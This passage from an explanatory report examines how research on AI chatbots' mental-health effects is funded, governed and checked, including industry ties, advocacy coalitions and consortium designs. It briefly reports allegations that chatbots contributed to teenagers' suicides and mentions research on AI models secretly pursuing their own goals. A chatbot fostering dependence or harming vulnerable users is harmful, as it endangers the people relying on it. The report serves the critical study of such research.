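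Matias and Epps argue that OpenAI's largest mental health award, at less than a sixth of the median NIMH grant, was too small to pay for the large samples and clinical support that such work needs. They also argue that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use its products, and that inconclusive studies help a company defending itself in court by making the science look uncertain. Researchers who take company money can also lose the trust of the people they need to interview. In Matias and Epps's own projects, grieving families refused to talk to scientists funded by the companies the families blamed.

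Small grants can pay for useful research, which is the best reply to the point about money. Participant payments for the "cognitive debt" study outlined earlier would total about $25,600. A team could validate a dependence questionnaire, or test how chatbots respond to slang for self-harm, for less than $100,000. More than 1,000 teams applied, which suggests that other money was scarce, and many of the projects might not have happened without the grants. The later teenage programme also partly addresses the complaint, since its $1 million maximum is well above the NIMH median.

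Company involvement doesn't always produce results that suit the company. The trial by MIT and OpenAI reported that heavier users fared worse, a finding newspapers could easily have turned into a headline about harm. Matias and Epps exaggerate when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results.

But $100,000 would not cover the payments, about $250,000, for a trial that could detect an effect as small as the one in the deactivation study. None of the three programmes offers company data, so the reply about money does not answer the more serious complaint. OpenAI could address that complaint without publishing anyone's conversations, for example by sending researchers the usage records of participants who agree.

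Matias and Epps want AI companies to give 3 to 5 percent of their research budgets to independent safety science, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson. The Human Genome Project set aside that share for ethical, legal and social questions. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would give $300 million to $500 million of it. OpenAI's three programmes on mental health and young people total roughly $7.5 million.

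### Whether industry ties change findings

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They found such ties in 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent mentioned any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties that the authors should have disclosed.

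The 49 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper counts if even one author has a tie. Only 21 percent of individual authors had one. If authors formed random groups of three, about half of their papers would include at least one author with a tie. Collaborating with a company's employee also counts as a tie, although it may involve no money.

The concentration of ties is more worrying. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more papers in these journals had a tie. So did a third of the academic editors. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the others, though this could be because company data make for more interesting papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that authors, editors or reviewers had ties in 80 percent of cases, but this figure is less certain because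 it relies on 82 reviewers who let the journals publish their names.

The study didn't test whether ties changed anyone's results, but it did find that ties varied by topic. Papers about people sharing false news had more ties than average, and papers about how platforms work had fewer. Companies might prefer research into users' faults over research into the product's faults. For mental health, the subject closest to chatbots and loneliness, the share of papers with ties was about average.

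Evidence that industry money affects findings comes from other fields. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on drugs, nutrition and passive smoking in which studies with industry links leaned towards the results the industry preferred. Funding can have this effect even if no researcher changes a method or hides a result. Suppose five teams run short chatbot trials, which tend to find benefits, and five run year-long ones, which tend to find harm. Each team can afford one study. If a company pays the first five teams to run three studies each, 15 of the 20 studies will come from teams that tend to find benefits.

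A good test for company influence on AI research would be to compare studies of the same question with similar designs, and see whether those with company ties report more favourable effects. A living review could make this routine by recording each study's funding next to its result. The researchers who code the results should not know who funded each study. There are probably too few long trials for this comparison now, but there may soon be enough short experiments on sycophancy or companionship.

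Such work also needs checking. Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld their dataset because it would identify individual scientists, so critics would have to rebuild it from public records. They were unusually open about their own links, which include Microsoft funding for a research centre that some of them belong to.

Campaign groups can bias research in the same way. If a charity that wants to ban companion apps paid for three studies from each of the five teams that run year-long trials, 15 of the 20 studies would come from teams that tend to find harm. The charity wouldn't own the product's data, but it might control access to bereaved families or to people who say a chatbot harmed them. A study that recruits only through such a group will describe serious cases well but greatly overestimate how common they are.

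Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted only industry ties, so their results can't show whether funding from campaign groups is a smaller problem than funding from industry. Article 40 has the same gap, since it requires independence from commercial interests but not from campaign groups. The questions readers would ask OpenAI also apply to a campaign group that funds research: who chose the projects, who saw the results first, and whether the researchers could publish a result the funder disliked.

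### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A promise of independence is hard to verify, but outsiders can check a contract, a list of names or a public register.

AI companies could commit to paying into a pooled fund for several years, with contributions set by a fixed formula based on, for example, their number of users. No single company could then punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money. Because the companies share some interests, such as avoiding costly regulation, the fund should also include public money.

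A panel from outside the companies should choose both the research questions and the projects to fund. If companies set the questions, they could fund excellent research on parental controls and none on whether teenagers should use companion chatbots at all. The fund should publish the panel members' names and financial interests, including any funding from campaign groups.

Researchers need a written right to publish. A company may reasonably check a draft for private information, but it should have a fixed time limit, perhaps 30 days, and no power to block the paper. The fund should also publicly list every project and its planned analysis at the start. If results from only seven of ten listed projects have been published three years later, readers will know to ask about the other three.

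Finally, before the study begins, the contract should guarantee researchers access to specific data. For a trial on loneliness, these might be the model version each participant used, whether memory was on and how long they chatted each day, all shared with the participant's consent. The company should keep the data for several years and let a second team analyse them in a secure system under the same conditions.

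## Ways to organise the field

Someone has to run a pooled fund, keep a public register of projects and decide which studies come first. Several organisations set out in 2026 to coordinate research on AI's psychosocial effects. By December, most had produced plans and recommendations rather than studies.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

The most ambitious of these organisations is the AI Psychological Research Coalition. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), talks about forming it began in September 2025. They involved the psychologists Zak Stein and Mitch Prinstein, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and the Human Change Foundation, which campaigns to protect children from the effects of digital technology. Stein founded the coalition as a US non-profit. Its backers include Prinstein's research centre at the University of North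 Carolina at Chapel Hill.

The AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition launched on 20 February 2026. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns against marketing to children and backs the coalition, announced that the coalition aimed to document the risks of AI, inform product design and public policy, and help clinicians recognise and treat health conditions related to AI.

At the launch the coalition also asked the public for stories. Adults who had noticed significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after long use of AI, in themselves or someone they knew, could describe them anonymously in 10 to 15 minutes. Such stories may reveal a kind of harm that no questionnaire covers yet, but they can't show how common it is. The wording allows for positive changes, but people who experienced them are less likely to respond to a coalition with "harms" in its name.

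A new coalition on AI's impact on mental health held its first conference, by invitation only, at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. It expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, and the organisers put them in working groups with campaigners, policy specialists, journalists and funders. Lawyers and parents also attended, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*. One speaker was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI.

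Two days later, the AI Psychological Research Coalition announced the outcome in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles lists the seven areas where participants agreed research is urgent. The questions in the table are illustrations and not part of the agenda.

| Research area | A question it could cover |
|---|---|
| Mental illness, including crises and deaths | Do chatbots make psychosis worse in people already at risk? |
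| Cognitive functioning, including learning | Do students write worse essays after they stop using ChatGPT? |
| Social functioning, including attachment | Do people with a companion app see less of their friends? |
| Processes within a person, such as managing emotions and forming an identity | Can people who confide in a chatbot still calm down without it? |
| Overreliance and dependency | Can heavy users cut down when they want to? |
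| Knowledge and information | Do people check what a chatbot tells them? |
| Human development, especially in children and adolescents | Does the same chatbot affect 12-year-olds and adults differently? |

Only two of the seven areas, mental illness and dependency, are mainly about harm, so researchers could report benefits in the other five. The areas also overlap. A study of a teenager who can't stop talking to a companion app would belong to at least three. The agenda doesn't rank the areas, choose measures or name a first study, so two teams could follow it and still produce results that nobody can combine.

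The participants' action plan is more practical and includes shared research infrastructure, a living literature review, and coordination between academics, campaign groups and industry. The coalition would also help research teams and non-profit policy groups to find funding and publicise their work. Legal, policy and public health organisations promised to work with psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

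Shared infrastructure is probably the most useful item, since most teams still build their own tests. The help with publicity needs more care, because journalists prefer studies that find harm to studies that find no effect, and a press office that serves campaigners as well as scientists has little reason to correct that bias.

### Campaign groups as founders

The coalition's literature review describes the project as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Critics could reasonably worry that several of the people and groups involved had reached conclusions before the research began. In September 2025, the month the talks started, Prinstein (2025) told the US Senate that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". The Center for Humane Technology was an expert consultant to the lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and has argued that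 ChatGPT contributed to his death. The Center, the Human Change Foundation and the Future of Life Institute all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Institute was also a partner in the conference, where its representative declared "a public health emergency".

Some participants also have money at stake. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which sent representatives, sues technology companies on behalf of families. Its cases get stronger if researchers conclude that a product caused harm.

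The Human Change Foundation pays to publicise research from Prinstein's centre, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Tips for parents to keep in mind when shopping for devices* (2025). That article tells parents that heavy social media use in early adolescence "changes brain development". The more cautious explanation underneath is that children who used social media heavily went on to show unusual brain changes, which suggests that early use "may disrupt" development. This kind of slip from correlation to cause can happen unintentionally, but a grant for outreach helps it reach more parents.

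The coalition's backers may still be right. Prinstein's advice to the Senate is sound for measures that cost little and are easy to undo. But people who have committed themselves to a position in public or in court have something to lose by announcing that they found no harm.

Researchers also have good reason to work with campaigners, who know families with experiences so rare that a random sample of a thousand users might not include one. Campaigners can also raise money that doesn't come from AI companies and tell researchers which findings a legislator could use. Around 1990, AIDS activists in the United States won places on the committees that planned drug trials, and some later pressed for larger and more rigorous trials than the drug companies wanted.

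Campaigners help most when choosing questions and finding participants, and are most likely to cause bias when analysing and announcing results. The coalition could therefore let its campaign groups propose studies, have researchers without a public position analyse the data, and release every result to everyone on a date set beforehand. SmarterArticles lists no such rule. The Center for Humane Technology's *What is AI doing to humans* calls for a field with "genuine independence from AI developers" but doesn't ask for independence from campaigners.

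Outsiders will be able to check which studies the coalition has publicised. Suppose half of all sound studies find harm, and the coalition publicises ten sound studies. If it chose them without regard to their results, the chance that all ten found harm would be 1 in 1,024.

### Other groups and calls for research

A second coalition, the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, is partly company-funded. On 12 November, OpenAI announced in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* that it had signed a charter at the Paris Peace Forum and pledged $2 million to the coalition's scientific research network. The money will help the network develop tools that measure AI's risks and opportunities for children.

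Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network's published findings will include negative and inconclusive ones. These terms are stronger than those of OpenAI's own grants for research on teenagers, which only encourage publication, and clearer than anything in the Chapel Hill plan. But teams could control their conclusions without choosing what to measure, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement who will make that choice. A company that competes on a measure would benefit if the measure left out the company's weak points.

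The Center for Humane Technology is assembling a small steering group of researchers and practitioners to map the field and find out where help would matter most, perhaps starting with access to data. It is also building its own evaluation to learn about the difficulties first-hand. Through its Humane Evals programme, it is asking researchers what data they need. One of its models is UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers worldwide study their data. Only about one in twenty of the people invited to join did so, and they were healthier than average, so a similar archive of donated chats would need to correct for who volunteers.

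On 29 January, a centre at the Delft University of Technology ran an online workshop, linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), for more than 30 specialists. According to Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being*, their first recommendation covers all generative AI, including a chatbot bought to draft emails, and not just products meant for mental health care. The workshop also recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. No government or company has to follow these recommendations.

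In July *The Lancet Psychiatry* published a position paper by Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors, including John Torous. According to SmarterArticles, the paper describes research on AI in mental health as fragmented, with inconsistent standards. Its first priority is better evidence, including standard safety tests and comparative trials, which would avoid the waiting-list comparisons that Torous had criticised earlier. Its other priorities concern ethics and patients' views, the role of clinicians, and how health services adopt AI.

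All these groups want common methods, but each could develop its own. If the coalition, the Paris network and the Center for Humane Technology each produce a different measure of dependence, researchers will have three more scales instead of a common one.

### What happened in psychiatric genetics

Research on the genetics of depression shows why a field might need a central organisation and how long many researchers can share a mistake. From the 1990s, psychiatrists picked "candidate genes" that had a plausible role in the brain and compared their variants, usually in a few hundred people. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues published a study of 847 young adults from New Zealand. They reported that people with one variant of a serotonin gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and hundreds of papers on the gene followed.

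In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had most often linked to depression, each the subject of at least ten studies. They used samples of 62,000 to 443,000 people, preregistered their analyses, and tried several definitions of depression and of hardship. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes did.

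The original studies had been far too small. Suppose a variant accounts for 0.02 percent of the variation in people's risk of depression, which is realistic for a single common variant. A study of 500 people has about a 6 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold, hardly better than the 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A study would need about 39,000 people for 80 percent power. Geneticists who scan the whole genome run the equivalent of a million tests, so they divide the threshold by a million and need about 200,000 people for the same power.

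This history suggests that a claim doesn't become trustworthy just because many researchers have studied it. The candidate-gene researchers shared questions, journals and conferences, and they repeated one another's work for more than a decade. But their samples were small, and each team could choose which kind of stress, which measure of depression and which participants to report.

Psychiatric geneticists then changed how they worked. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, which began in 2007, pooled data from many research groups and analysed all of it in the same way. In 2013 it published a study of about 9,200 people with depression, which found no variant that met the strict threshold. It kept collecting data, and by 2018 it had about 135,000 cases and reported 44 regions of the genome linked to depression.

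AI researchers could copy most of this by pooling individual data instead of published averages, fixing the analysis in advance, publishing null results and sharing the credit. They would also need far fewer people. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation accounts for 0.25 percent of the variation in an outcome, about twelve times as much as the variant in the example. Twenty laboratories with 157 people each could detect it by pooling their data.

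Genetics is only a partial model for research on AI's effects, because loneliness can lead someone to use a chatbot, whereas depression can't change the genes a person was born with. Pooling surveys would not show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, so a consortium would need randomised trials, which are harder to organise than the collection of blood samples.

Geneticists could take their time because DNA collected in 2007 was just as usable in 2018. A chatbot from 2024 may no longer exist, so an AI consortium would have to run its trials at about the same time or store the models it used.

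Large samples also had a drawback in genetics. To reach hundreds of thousands of participants, researchers accepted crude measures, in some cases little more than whether a person had ever sought help for nerves or depression. In 2020 Na Cai and colleagues found that studies using such loose definitions pick up genetic signals that aren't specific to depression. AI researchers will face the same temptation if a company offers them access to a million users but lets them ask only one survey question.

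### Comparing five forms of organisation

A consortium is only one of the options. The table compares five forms in their typical versions, though real organisations often mix them.

| Form | Who sets the questions | Who pays | How it can protect dissent | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose network | Each team | Each team's own funders | Nobody can overrule a team | Teams duplicate work, and their results don't fit together |
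| Multi-laboratory consortium | Members, by vote or outside review | Members' grants and a central fund | Members can run a rival protocol | One flaw in the shared protocol affects every laboratory |
| Central institute | A director and a board | One or two large funders | Secure jobs and a written right to publish | The research follows the director's or funder's interests |
| Standards body | Companies and invited experts | Companies or governments | Recorded votes and minority statements | It agrees on a weak standard, or fixes a poor measure in place |
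| Assessment panel | The government or academy that appoints it | The same government or academy | The report prints disagreements | It goes out of date, or summarises poor studies with great authority |

Loose networks cost little to run and are already common. The programme of the Psychology of Technology Institute's *New Directions in Research on the Psychology of Technology 2026 Conference* (2026) listed Dunigan Folk, who led the year-long loneliness study, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also included a talk on ImpactBench. eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health* describes a meeting between academics and several AI companies, including Character.AI. At such meetings, a critic can question someone who works on the product, but nobody has to do anything differently afterwards.

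Standards make sense where experts already agree on what a chatbot should do. Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist* describes a two-day workshop, held at OpenAI's office, on how chatbots should respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. The organisers chose that subject partly because there was strong consensus about the stakes. Experts don't yet know which chatbot behaviours cause emotional dependence, so a standard on dependence would be premature.

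Who convenes the experts also matters. Open Minds' *Spring Health Convenes ‘AI In Mental Health Safety & Ethics Council’* reports that Spring Health, which sells mental health care to employers, supports a council that aims to set universal standards. The company may well want good standards, but it would also gain from standards its products already meet.

An institute can take on work that takes years. The US National Science Foundation is giving $20 million over five years to one based at Brown University, ten times OpenAI's pledge in Paris. According to CPS-VO's *Researchers Launch National AI Institute Focused on Mental Health at Brown University*, computer scientists there will work with psychologists and neuroscientists on trustworthy AI assistants, with a focus on mental health. Since the institute's purpose is to develop better AI, someone else should test how its assistants affect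 people.

Panels can show the public where experts disagree. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* sets out what is known and unknown without requiring its contributors to agree. But a panel depends on existing studies and on which of them it reads. The three assessments of social media, for example, had hardly any references in common.

A consortium looks like the best way to study questions such as whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, because the field mainly lacks large randomised trials. One model is the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of psychology laboratories founded in 2017 whose members choose studies together and collect data around the world.

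A consortium's greatest weakness is that its laboratories can all share the same flaw. Giving half of them a protocol written by researchers who expect the opposite result can reduce this problem, which makes the answer more accurate as well as fairer. By the earlier formula, if twenty laboratories use one protocol and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average result is 33.5 percent of a single laboratory's. If ten of them use the rival protocol instead, and the correlation is still 0.3 within each protocol but only 0.1 between the two, the variance falls to 23.5 percent with no extra participants.

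### The charge of insularity in AI safety

Much of the research on the safety of AI systems developed outside universities, in companies and small non-profits, because academic computer science departments couldn't match their computing power or speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many researchers post their work on LessWrong, an online forum, where they can get detailed comments quickly.

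Transformer argues that the field has become a closed circle. Its researchers often share funders, offices and friends, and many come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in that movement, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. METR, where Ajeya Cotra works, recruited from the same circle of companies and funders. The idea that validity belongs to a field therefore comes from a community that critics accuse of checking its own work.

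Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models rediscover old methods because they don't take part in mainstream academic conferences and journals. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warned that people who worry about a danger may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the ape projects, changed his mind about his chimpanzee's language ability after recordings showed that teachers had often prompted its signs.

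The evidence that the community is insular comes mostly from interviews and examples. Close ties between researchers don't prove that their results are wrong, and a sharp comment on LessWrong within a day may be more useful than a careless peer review after six months. A better test of whether the results are reliable would be to have outsiders repeat a random sample of the community's findings and compare the success rate with that of ordinary computer science.

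Research on AI's psychosocial effects has so far stayed closer to universities, so it uses psychology's methods and shares its delays. It could still become insular. Several of the best-known experiments share authors, and the Center for Humane Technology backs the Chapel Hill coalition, convenes its own steering group and has worked on a lawsuit. A close-knit group of people who fear that chatbots harm users could over-interpret a transcript as easily as people who fear that AI systems are scheming. It would help if each steering group included a few respected researchers who doubt that the harm is large.

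### Careers in checking

Replications need researchers who are employed to do them, but a young psychologist who spends two years repeating someone else's trial currently takes a career risk. A consortium could reduce that risk by paying for the work directly. With $10 million a year, it could set aside 15 percent, or $1.5 million, for checking studies. That would employ six researchers at $150,000 each and leave $600,000 for participants, which would cover two trials large enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

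Psychologists who want better data or pay can move to industry. In 2026 the Association for Psychological Science held its first Industry Day. The association's *Science, Industry, and AI* (2026) describes a standing-room-only session on leaving academia for company jobs. Sara Johansen, for example, founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford and now leads mental health product policy at OpenAI, where she helps direct research on how AI affects well-being.

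Psychologists who join AI companies may be able to get a safeguard into a product within weeks, but they may not be free to publish what they learn. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers began to avoid projects that they didn't expect to be approved. If the field's best psychologists move to companies, researchers could therefore know more in total while the public learns less.

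A good trial also needs psychologists and engineers to work together. ImpactBench divides the work between experts who submit benchmarks and a team that automates them, but a trial with participants needs closer cooperation. An engineer has to keep the chatbot unchanged for six months, and a psychologist has to notice if the control group starts using a different one. Few psychology departments can afford a full-time engineer, but ten laboratories in a consortium could share one who stores models and records every update.

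Yan and Zhang define the psychological science of AI as covering all mental and behavioural processes related to AI, including how people design it. A university could therefore hire several specialists in the subject without employing anyone who studies how chatbots affect their users.

Critics have fewer places to publish than people with new results. Some journals print comments, but these can appear long after a study makes headlines, as happened with the "cognitive debt" study. *AI for Social Science Research Methods*, a conference that grew out of workshops at Yale, welcomes critical and negative results and covers how to replicate a study when models change, but it is about AI as a research tool, not AI's effects on users. The Chapel Hill coalition could give critics a place to publish by attaching signed criticisms, and the original researchers' replies, to each study in its living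 review. Anyone who looked up a study would see the criticisms, and critics would have signed work to show a hiring committee.

People who check published studies should not be paid according to what they find. A programme called ERROR, which researchers at the University of Bern started in 2024, pays people to examine influential papers and adds a bonus for finding mistakes. The bonus rewards careful reading, but it also gives checkers a reason to make a small mistake sound serious. Replicators on a fixed salary don't have this incentive.
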